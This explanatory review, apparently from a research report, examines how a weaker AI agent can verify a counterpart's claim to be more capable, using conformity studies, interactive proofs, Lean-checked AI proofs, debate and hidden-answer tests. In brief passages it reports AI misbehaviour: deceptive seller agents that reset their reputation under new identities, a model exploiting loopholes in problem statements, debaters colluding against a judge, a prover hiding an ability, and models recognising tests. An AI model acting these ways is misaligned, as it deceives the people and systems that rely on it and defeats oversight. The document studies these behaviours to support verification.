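Following the experts made the models less accurate overall. When all nine experts were wrong, the models answered 63.5% of the passage questions correctly. Even if the models had been right every time the experts were, they would have averaged about 82%, and every model scored at least 87% without advice. However, the models could not have known that these experts were right only half the time. Real experts usually do better, so giving weight to the word "expert" may be a sensible habit that led to mistakes in this experiment.

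Bajaj and Tiganj also tested how models respond when one human and one other language model disagree. The models changed their original answers in only 4% to 13% of cases. When they did change, and the human was an expert, they sided with the human 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, they sided with the other language model 60% to 72% of the time. So a counterpart would probably influence one of these models more by attributing its answer to a human expert than by admitting that a language model produced it. The prompts gave no information about how capable the other language models were.

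### Peers who are right and peers who are wrong

Qu and colleagues separated helpful from harmful influence. They gave four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, science and general knowledge. Each model answered alone, then read six peers' answers, given without reasoning, and answered again.

In the baseline condition, three of the six peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers chose the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six chose the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones.

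Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are much easier to mislead than to correct, since wrong peers raised the rate at which models were misled by 47 points, while right peers raised the rate at which they were corrected by only 19. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The right answer already had the most support in the baseline, so unanimous support for it was a smaller change than unanimous support for a wrong answer. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder, as the researchers note.

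Individual models also differed widely from the averages. When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it ended up about as accurate as they were. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%, so it resisted most bad advice but gained little from good advice.

To test the effect of authority, Qu and colleagues gave some peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". When the peers were split, giving one of them a title made the results slightly worse. The models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers instead of 15.6%, and corrected 30.4% of their wrong ones instead of 32.7%. When the peers were unanimous, a title raised each rate by only two or three percentage points.

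A second test raised the number of peers with titles from one to five. The models became about 30 points more likely to switch to the answer those peers gave when it was right, and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. All the peers with titles gave one answer and the rest gave another, so adding titles also changed how many peers agreed. With five titles, five of the six peers gave the same answer, so some of the increase must come from the size of the majority. But the increase was almost the same for right and wrong answers, and nothing suggests that the models were checking whether the answer was right.

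Asking the models to think carefully did not solve this. When they had to reason step by step, they abandoned 36.5% of their right answers when faced with six wrong peers, down from 63.9% in the comparison runs, but they also accepted fewer corrections from peers who were right. Asking them to reconsider after they had answered cut that rate to 41.2%, but also cut successful corrections by unanimous peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. This second prompt mostly sent models back to their original answer. A planner with such a prompt would accept fewer false claims from its counterpart, but also fewer useful corrections.

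### Peers of the same kind

Agents may also treat each other differently depending on whether they run on the same kind of model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models on nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles. Each model saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer. When told nothing about who the peers were, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then divided the participants into groups.

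| How the prompt divided participants | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The differences from 13.3% for humans and for the model's own family could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The colours, which had no meaning, produced the largest drop.

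The comparison with GPT models comes closest to the planner's situation, because OpenAI's GPT family includes systems far more capable than small open models such as Llama-3.2-3B, which was one of the 12. The models followed GPT peers less than half as often as peers from their own family. If the GPT name had signalled superior ability to them, they should have followed GPT peers more often. The lower rate doesn't show that the name signalled inferior ability, because the prompt drew attention to the boundary between groups, and an arbitrary boundary had a stronger effect.

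Since the peers were always wrong, every model that followed them gave a worse answer, and distrust of outsiders improved accuracy. That distrust would presumably have reduced accuracy if the outsiders had been right, but Soffer and colleagues did not test unanimous peers who were right. They did add a single peer who gave the right answer. In the classic experiments on humans, one such ally cut how often people followed a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. But when the majority came from a model's own group, a correct ally from that group made almost no difference, and a correct ally from the other group raised the rate of following the majority from 16.7% to 21.4%. If a capable counterpart built on an unfamiliar model points out a mistake made by a planner's own group, the planner might therefore become more likely to follow its group.

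Soffer and colleagues also described the peers as "safety-aligned" or not, with no other group label. Models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the peers were described as safety-aligned, and 6.2% of the time when they were described as not safety-aligned. A system's safety has little to do with its ability to compare lines or solve logic puzzles, so the models seem to have treated the safety label as evidence of competence at these tasks.

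Reasoning before answering cut the basic rate from 13.3% to 6.7% and left most differences between groups too small to distinguish from chance. That is encouraging for newer models, many of which reason by default. But group identity may arise among such agents without anyone assigning it. Soffer and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reported that the agents had begun to call themselves "the swarm" and were under strong pressure to conform to the group's norms.

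### A specialised prediction tool

According to research that Soffer and colleagues review, larger models are generally less likely to go along with a wrong majority. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite trend when the source was a specialised tool. They asked agents to sort academic papers into 40 subject areas. The tool, a graph neural network, predicted each paper's subject from its text and the papers linked to it by citations. The agent received this prediction with a confidence score, then gave its own answer.

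The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, could hardly operate the tool. The agent with 1.5 billion gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time, the one with 3 billion 97% of the time, and the one with 7 billion 98% of the time. The tool was changing these agents' answers, since without it the largest agent gave the same answer as with it in only 17% to 37% of cases.

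The next table shows the largest agent's accuracy by how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its subject. In the last column, the agent could look up the neighbours' known subjects but did not have the prediction tool.

| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent alone | Prediction tool alone | Agent with prediction tool | Agent with neighbour lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
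| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% |

Wang and Vemuri call the agent a parrot and stress the accuracy it loses by following the tool. Picking the best of the agent's three methods for each paper with hindsight would have raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points. But following the tool made the agent far more accurate than it was alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent, which disagreed with the tool more often, scored 12 to 28 points below the tool. For agents this weak at the task, agreeing more often mostly improved accuracy.

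Knowing when to disagree was also hard. The researchers built several automatic rules to choose between the methods, using signals such as the tool's confidence and how far a paper's neighbours agreed. They estimated that even the best such rule would recover at most about a third of what was possible with hindsight. The agent's clearer failure was that it barely checked. The tool offered a separate score meant to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong, and the agent could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made only one.

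The result doesn't carry over directly to agents that meet each other. The agents had instructions to consult their tools, so larger models may have agreed more partly because they were better at following instructions. All the agents came from one family of small models. The tool made no claims about its general ability, had nothing to gain from the agents' trust, and was better at the task than they were. Wang and Vemuri show that an agent can let another system's output replace its own judgement almost completely, and that making the agent larger, at least up to 7 billion parameters, doesn't prevent this. They didn't test how the agents would treat a bad tool that described itself as a good one.

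### Buyers and sellers

Unlike that tool, sellers gain when a buyer believes them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that this gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

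Customers in this market gained less when a search returned 100 sellers instead of three. Their total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the sellers they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable sellers, and that some of these reply early and win the sale. A planner that searched a large agent registry the same way might hire the first counterpart to answer, before comparing any claims.

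*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studied sellers who lie about quality. Twelve AI sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceptive agent controlled some of the sellers and advertised its cars, which were all in poor condition, as better than they were. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, which was the share of positive ratings among its last ten. They also saw their own recent purchases and the actual quality of each car.

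The buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4, all much newer than the models in most of the label experiments, and they mostly avoided deceptive sellers. When three of the twelve sellers were deceptive, those three took less than 5% of the revenue, compared with the 25% they would have taken if buyers had chosen sellers at random and paid them all the same. When nine were deceptive, they took 10% to 17%, compared with 75% under random choice, and Gemini buyers were deceived least often. The buyers avoided deceptive sellers partly by buying less, and bids fell from about ten per round to six.

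Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while those of deceptive sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference systematically. The researchers then told Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation, and to look for patterns across listings. With six deceptive sellers, these instructions cut the deceptive sellers' share of revenue by about 30%, and the buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The buyers had therefore been neglecting useful information in the reputation scores or in the other clues the prompt mentioned.

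When a deceptive seller's reputation score dropped below 0.3, the agent behind it abandoned that identity and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. A buyer who saw a score of 0.8 therefore couldn't tell from the score alone whether the seller was fairly good or a bad one under a new name. The number of ratings behind the score would help to tell them apart.

### Do these cues track ability?

How reliable a title or expert label is depends on what the person who assigned it knew. In the label experiments, the labels came from the prompt, and a model might reasonably assume that the prompt's writer had checked them. It would have no such reason to believe a counterpart that described itself in the same words. If models give both the same weight, a counterpart can gain influence just by giving itself a title. None of the experiments compares labels supplied by the prompt with labels that counterparts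 give themselves.

Models also change their answers more often when their peers sound confident and when they are unsure themselves, according to earlier studies that Qu and colleagues review. But a system's confidence is weak evidence that it is better than another, since many models are overconfident to different degrees. A model that changes its answer may also have changed its belief less than the new answer suggests. In Qu and colleagues' own experiment, models that changed their answer to match unanimous peers reported slightly less confidence than those that changed it after hearing from peers who disagreed with one another.

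Agreement is good evidence only when those who agree reached their answers independently, but Qu and colleagues' models followed a majority with no sign that its members had done so. Shared identity is an even worse guide. A model's family might be evidence of its ability if the listener knew that family's record on the task, but Group Blue and Group Green have no such record. The order in which offers arrive isn't evidence of ability either.

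None of these studies isolates the effect of a counterpart's own unverified claim to be more capable. Barkett's junior models and Bajaj and Tiganj's models learned about their partners from the experimenter. *Magentic Marketplace* comes closer, because some restaurants claimed awards they had not won, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide. Those claims were about food, though, and the awards had no value to the customers, who wanted only certain dishes and amenities at a low price. A buyer that believed them would have made a different mistake from a planner that believed a false claim of accounting skill.

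A direct test would not be hard to run. An experimenter could have a model solve problems alongside partners that really are stronger or weaker, and let it see their answers. In some trials, the partner would also say, "I am far more capable than you." Any difference in the model's behavior between trials with and without that sentence would be the effect of the claim. If the effect were as large for weak partners as for strong ones, the model would be responding to the claim regardless of the partner's actual ability.

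## Can a weaker system verify what it could not do itself?

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, so a weaker system can sometimes confirm a result it could not have produced. Factoring is the standard example. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes twenty-four attempts, but someone who is told that the factors are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, while a laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

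The same check can test a claim of ability, such as "I can factor 250-digit numbers", as long as the planner chooses the number. If the counterpart chose the number, it could multiply two primes and know the factors without having factored anything. The planner does not need to know the factors in advance or understand the counterpart's method.

### A test with two graphs

Other true claims have no such convenient answer. A graph, in mathematics, is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a prover, the strong party that makes a claim, wants to convince a verifier, the weak party that checks it. If the claim is that two graphs are the same, the prover can supply the renumbering. If the claim is that they are different, the prover has to show that no renumbering works, and nobody knows a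 short answer that shows this for every pair of graphs.

In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the prover to show it by answering questions:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new renumbering.

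Suppose graph A is a single loop through six points, with the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. Graph B is two triangles, with the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4. A verifier that can only count cannot tell them apart, because both have six points, six lines and two lines at each point. The verifier picks B by coin flip and renumbers its points, which gives a copy with the lines 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–5, 3–5 and 2–3. An able prover follows the lines from 1 to 4 to 6 and returns to 1 after three steps. It would have taken six steps in A, so the prover answers B.

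Now suppose that B was really another single loop, 1–3, 3–5, 5–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–1. Any renumbered copy is then equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess the result of the coin toss. It has a one in two chance of passing each round, and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all twenty.

The test is therefore complete, meaning that an able prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. It is also sound, meaning that a prover with a false claim will almost certainly fail, whatever it does. Soundness matters a lot to a weaker system, because being good at describing itself does not help the stronger system guess a coin toss.

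A prover that could not tell two different graphs apart would also have to guess, so a prover with the ability is more than a million times as likely to give twenty right answers as one without it. In the earlier example, able counterparts were only 1.5 times as likely as others to claim ability. After twenty right answers, the planner's main worry should be whether the counterpart somehow saw the coin.

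If the verifier follows the rules, it also learns nothing about how the prover tells the graphs apart, because it already knew the right answer to each question. Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. In the contract example, such a proof would help the counterpart that could not otherwise prove its strength without giving away its bidding method, and that counterpart would have less excuse for refusing. But it would first have to turn "I am good at winning bids" into a mathematical claim. The graph test is mainly an illustration, since ordinary software can compare most graphs quickly.

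### What interactive proofs can do

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In their definition, the verifier's work may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claim, while the prover can do unlimited computation. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE. One of these problems is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size.

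Shamir built on a method for checking long sums. For example, a prover might claim to know the sum of the four values of f(x, y) = xy + x when x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 3. The prover first gives a formula in x for the sum over y. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random x and asks the prover to prove the formula's value there. They do the same for y. Finally, the verifier computes f once itself, at the random x and y.

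| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 3 | 4 |
| Prover's first formula | 3x | 2x + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Value to defend after the verifier picks x = 7 | 21 | 15 |
| Prover's second formula | 7y + 7 | 7y + 4 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 14 = 21 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| Prover's value after the verifier picks y = 5 | 42 | 39 |
| Verifier's own value for f(7, 5) | 42 | 42 |

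A prover that starts with a false total has to give a false first formula. Here the false formula, 2x + 1, equals the true one, 3x, only when x is 1. Unless the verifier picks 1, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round, and the verifier catches the error with its own calculation at the end. With 60 inputs instead of two, adding up every case would take more than a billion billion additions, but the verifier would need only 60 rounds.

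The method needs a precise claim, and "I am good at accounts" is too vague. It also needs random choices that the prover cannot predict. If the prover knew that x would be 7, it could find a false formula that gives the right value at 7. The prover must also do the long calculation. Shamir's theorem guarantees that a convincing proof exists, but for a difficult Hex position on a large board, it may be that no AI system will ever be able to produce one.

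The verifier can even be a weaker kind of machine than the prover. Quantum computers seem able to solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time, and not all of these have answers that are easy to check. Researchers already knew how to check a quantum computer with the help of a smaller one. Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that an ordinary computer can do the checking without that help.

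The protocol takes four messages. The verifier sends encryption keys, and the quantum computer commits to the quantum state it will measure. The verifier then chooses one of two tests, and the quantum computer sends back its measurements. The keys hide which properties of the state the verifier will examine, so a dishonest machine cannot prepare a state that looks right only for those properties.

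Unlike the graph test, this protocol is sound only against provers with limited computational power. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) explains that it relies on a problem called learning with errors being hard even for quantum computers. The problem is to recover secret numbers from a long list of equations that are all slightly wrong. This assumption is riskier when the prover may be better at mathematics than anyone who has studied the problem. AI systems have already found weaknesses in other cryptography, and Willison (2026) mentions some that Anthropic found with Claude, spending $100,000 on tokens.

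### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a mathematical proof usually takes an expert, but Lean, the proof checker that Khaitan and colleagues used, makes this largely mechanical. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from what came before. The person running Lean does not have to understand the proof or trust its author.

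On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. One of the results with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many problems are hard to find. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for many years and found much of the manuscript unclear. Aaronson was still fairly sure that the manuscript proved the conjecture, because of the Lean version.

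Readers of the other manuscripts have to rely on ordinary review. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

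A Lean proof establishes the formal statement of a theorem, which may differ from the theorem people have in mind. If someone carelessly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof that every positive even number is the sum of two primes. Under the usual definition, the corresponding claim about even numbers above 2 has remained unproven for centuries. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra exploited similar gaps in two of Khaitan and colleagues' problems.

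A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

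Lean checks the steps of a proof, so a weaker verifier can concentrate on whether the statement being proved is the right one. Five physicists did this after OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the written proof is 1,147 pages long and the physicists do not claim to understand it fully. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied.

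Checking a proof in Lean does not show how the model found it or how much computing it used. OpenAI says most of the 722 manuscripts came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, including a paper on the Riemann zeta function that people edited for readability. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

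The proofs also do not show how often the model fails. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives 9%, does not give the model's success rate, because one group can contain several results and the model may have solved problems that OpenAI left out. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model could not solve.

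Some mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. If it did, the release is a little like a factoring test in which the counterpart picks the number. The theorems would still be true, but they would be weaker evidence that the model could answer questions someone else chose.

### Two strong systems and a weaker judge

Where no formal proof is available, a second strong system may help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two strong AI systems could argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of new code. One system wrote it, and the other says one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes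 a step that uses an outside library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

In theory, debate is as powerful as an interactive proof. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. But real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can break an easy question into many very hard ones. Its opponent may then know there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it, as happened in early experiments.

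Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the opponent should assign a probability to each of the smaller claims instead of looking for the mistake. The first debater then loses unless it can identify a probability that is too high or too low. With this rule, an honest opponent can win on average against a false argument, using about as much computing as the dishonest debater. However, some correct arguments also lose. If an argument needs all twenty of its steps, and the opponent gives each an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version.

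Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities debate and judge. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were generally no better at misleading them. The researchers then estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even allowing for intermediate judges, if the debaters were 400 points ahead of the judge on a chess-style rating of general ability. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. In chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 10 games in 11. The 51.7% estimate comes from lines fitted to the results, so it is less certain than a direct measurement.

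Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate can help even when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, the same model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column below compares this setup with a judge that heard only from the proposer, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

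| Strong model and judge | Tasks | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
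| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The two pairs with the widest gaps both benefited, but they were also the only pairs that worked on puzzles, so the type of task may be part of the reason. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Where debate helped, a single objection from the critic worked as well as a longer exchange. By contrast, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of argument helped a deliberately weakened judge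 during training.

Debate can make the weakest judges less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, but Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

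Carro and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 argue unopposed for a single answer, which might be right or wrong. Human judges did not improve, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. A planner that hears only from its counterpart is in a similar position. It would do better with an independent critic that pointed to something it could look up, such as a particular invoice. Learning only that two stronger systems disagreed would still leave it to decide which one to believe. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, so a critic from the counterpart's own provider may offer little protection.

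### What a proof cannot show

A counterpart that proves a theorem without copying the proof shows that it can produce at least that result. The graph test prevents copying because every question is new, but the counterpart could still pass the questions to another system. That may not matter to a planner that only needs the work done, as long as the other system remains available.

Such proofs, however many there were, would not establish that a counterpart is "a far more capable system than you". That claim covers countless tasks that nobody has set, and many of them, such as writing a clear summary, have no result that can be proved correct. A system that settles an open conjecture may still confuse two suppliers in a ledger, and the planner would have to give it a sample of ordinary reconciliations to find out how often it does.

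Proving that an ability is absent is harder still. A prover that can tell two graphs apart can hide this by tossing its own coin to choose each answer. Its answers will then look just like those of a prover that has to guess. Getting all twenty wrong would reveal the ability, since a guesser would do that less than once in a million attempts, but the prover can easily avoid this by getting about half right.

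Mathematicians can prove that some tasks, such as writing 8,633 as the product of two even numbers, are impossible for every system. Such a proof cannot show that one particular counterpart is unable to alter a ledger that other systems can alter. For that, the planner would need evidence about the counterpart's situation, such as an access record showing that it has no permission to write to the ledger.

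## How can it test abilities that no single demonstration proves?

If a counterpart claims to get 92% of reconciliations right, the claim is about its accuracy over many jobs, so one correct result cannot settle whether the claim is true. An agent that is right only 55% of the time will probably get its first job right too. The planner has to set a series of jobs and count the mistakes. It must know the right answers to do this, but it doesn't need to be able to work them out itself.

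### Where known answers come from

In a hidden-answer test, the weaker system sets a task whose answer it already knows, and the stronger system does not know that the task is a test. The easiest tasks to find are cases that have already been solved. If an auditor has corrected last year's accounts, the weaker system can send the stronger one the uncorrected ledger and compare its corrections with the auditor's. The test fails if the stronger system has already seen the corrected version, perhaps because the company published it.

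The planner can also build a problem backwards from its solution. It takes a ledger that balances, enters one invoice twice, swaps two digits in a payment, and asks the counterpart to explain the difference. Planting an error is much easier than finding one. But the planner can plant only errors it can think of, and a counterpart might find all of those and still miss the stranger ones that appear when two companies merge their books.

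The planner could ask a question whose answer does not exist yet, such as which of this month's unmatched payments the bank will confirm as duplicates in two weeks. Nobody can leak or look up such an answer, but the planner has to wait for it.

Companies that pay people to label data have long used such tests. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), they commonly scatter questions with known answers among the regular ones, so that workers cannot anticipate or spot them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived two requirements for these questions, that their answers be highly certain and that they look like ordinary work. If 5% of the answers in the planner's key were wrong, an agent that is right 92% of the time would score about 87%.

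### How many tests

Suppose the counterpart gets nine out of ten hidden tests right. The probability of exactly nine is 10 × 0.92⁹ × 0.08 = 0.378 for an able agent, which is right 92% of the time, and 10 × 0.55⁹ × 0.45 = 0.021 for one that is right 55% of the time. An able agent is therefore about 18 times as likely to get this result. After hearing the claim, the planner put the probability that the counterpart was able at 27%, or odds of 18 to 48. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives nearly 7 to 1, or 87%.

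| Correct out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Planner's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 171 | 98% |
| 9 | 18 | 87% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 7% |

When the planner's belief is 87%, delegating is worth 4.9 on average, well above the 2 it earns by doing the job itself. Eight correct answers would leave its belief below the 68% it needs to delegate, so the pass mark is nine. In the earlier example, 66 counterparts claimed to be able. About 15 of the 18 that told the truth would pass, along with about one of the other 48. The planner can stop testing at the second mistake, and about 60% of the agents with a 55% success rate will reach that point within four tests.

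Testing is worthwhile only if enough work follows. Suppose each test costs the planner 1 in fees and preparation. If the planner then delegates to the counterparts that pass and otherwise does the work itself, it gains an average of 0.9 per later job compared with never delegating. Ten tests therefore recover their cost once the planner has 12 or more jobs to hand over.

Ten tests are enough here because 92% and 55% are far apart. The next table shows roughly how many tests the planner would need to tell an able agent from a slightly worse one, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

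| Success rate of the worse agent | Tests needed to tell it from a 92% agent |
|---|---|
| 55% | 15 |
| 75% | 50 |
| 85% | 220 |
| 90% | 2,200 |

Telling two success rates apart takes about four times as many tests when the gap between them is halved, but the planner often doesn't need to distinguish such close rates. It requires 80%, so agents that are right 90% and 92% of the time are both worth hiring. Telling 82% from 78% would take about 1,100 tests, but the planner would lose only 0.8 per job if it chose wrongly between delegating and doing the work itself. Small differences matter more when one mistake would be disastrous, but 100 correct answers in a row are weak evidence that an agent never errs, because an agent that gets 1% of jobs wrong has a 37% chance of the same score.

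All these figures assume independent tests. Ten versions of one ledger with different amounts might all pose the same difficulty, so the planner could learn little more from them than from a single test.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb for testing workers who estimate quantities such as prices. The number of control questions should be the square root of the number of answers the worker gives, so 10 for 100 answers and 100 for 10,000. The test is less informative when workers adjust their effort to it. If effort is fixed, the chance of misjudging a worker falls exponentially with the number of questions, n. In Liu and colleagues' model, where workers choose their effort with the test and the bonus in mind, the improvement follows the much slower rate of 1/√(n log n).

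### Easy ledgers and hard ones

An agent's overall success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose half the planner's ledgers are small and half are large. An able agent gets 99% of the small ones and 85% of the large ones right, for an average of 92%. The other type gets 95% of the small ones and 15% of the large ones right, for an average of 55%.

An able agent is then only (0.99/0.95)¹⁰ = 1.5 times as likely as an unable one to get ten small ledgers right. Ten correct answers are therefore no stronger evidence than the counterpart's own claim, and they raise the planner's belief that it is able from 27% to 36%. An able agent is (0.85/0.15)² = 32 times as likely to get two large ledgers right, so two correct answers on those raise the belief from 27% to 92%. The planner should also score small and large ledgers separately, since an agent that fails on large ones would still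 be well worth hiring for small ones.

Tests can also be too hard. If neither type can reconcile a ledger, the planner learns nothing from a failure. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when using factual questions to tell models apart. On common facts, other models matched a given model's answers 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure ones, the model matched its own earlier answers less than half the time. The most useful questions were in between, where the model repeated itself 84% to 93% of the time and others agreed with it 44% to 79% of the time. Those questions were used to identify models rather than measure their skill, but the planner likewise learns most from ledgers that able agents usually get right and others usually get wrong.

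### When the counterpart spots the test

A counterpart that recognises a test can take more care than usual or get help. This is a realistic worry with current models, since METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

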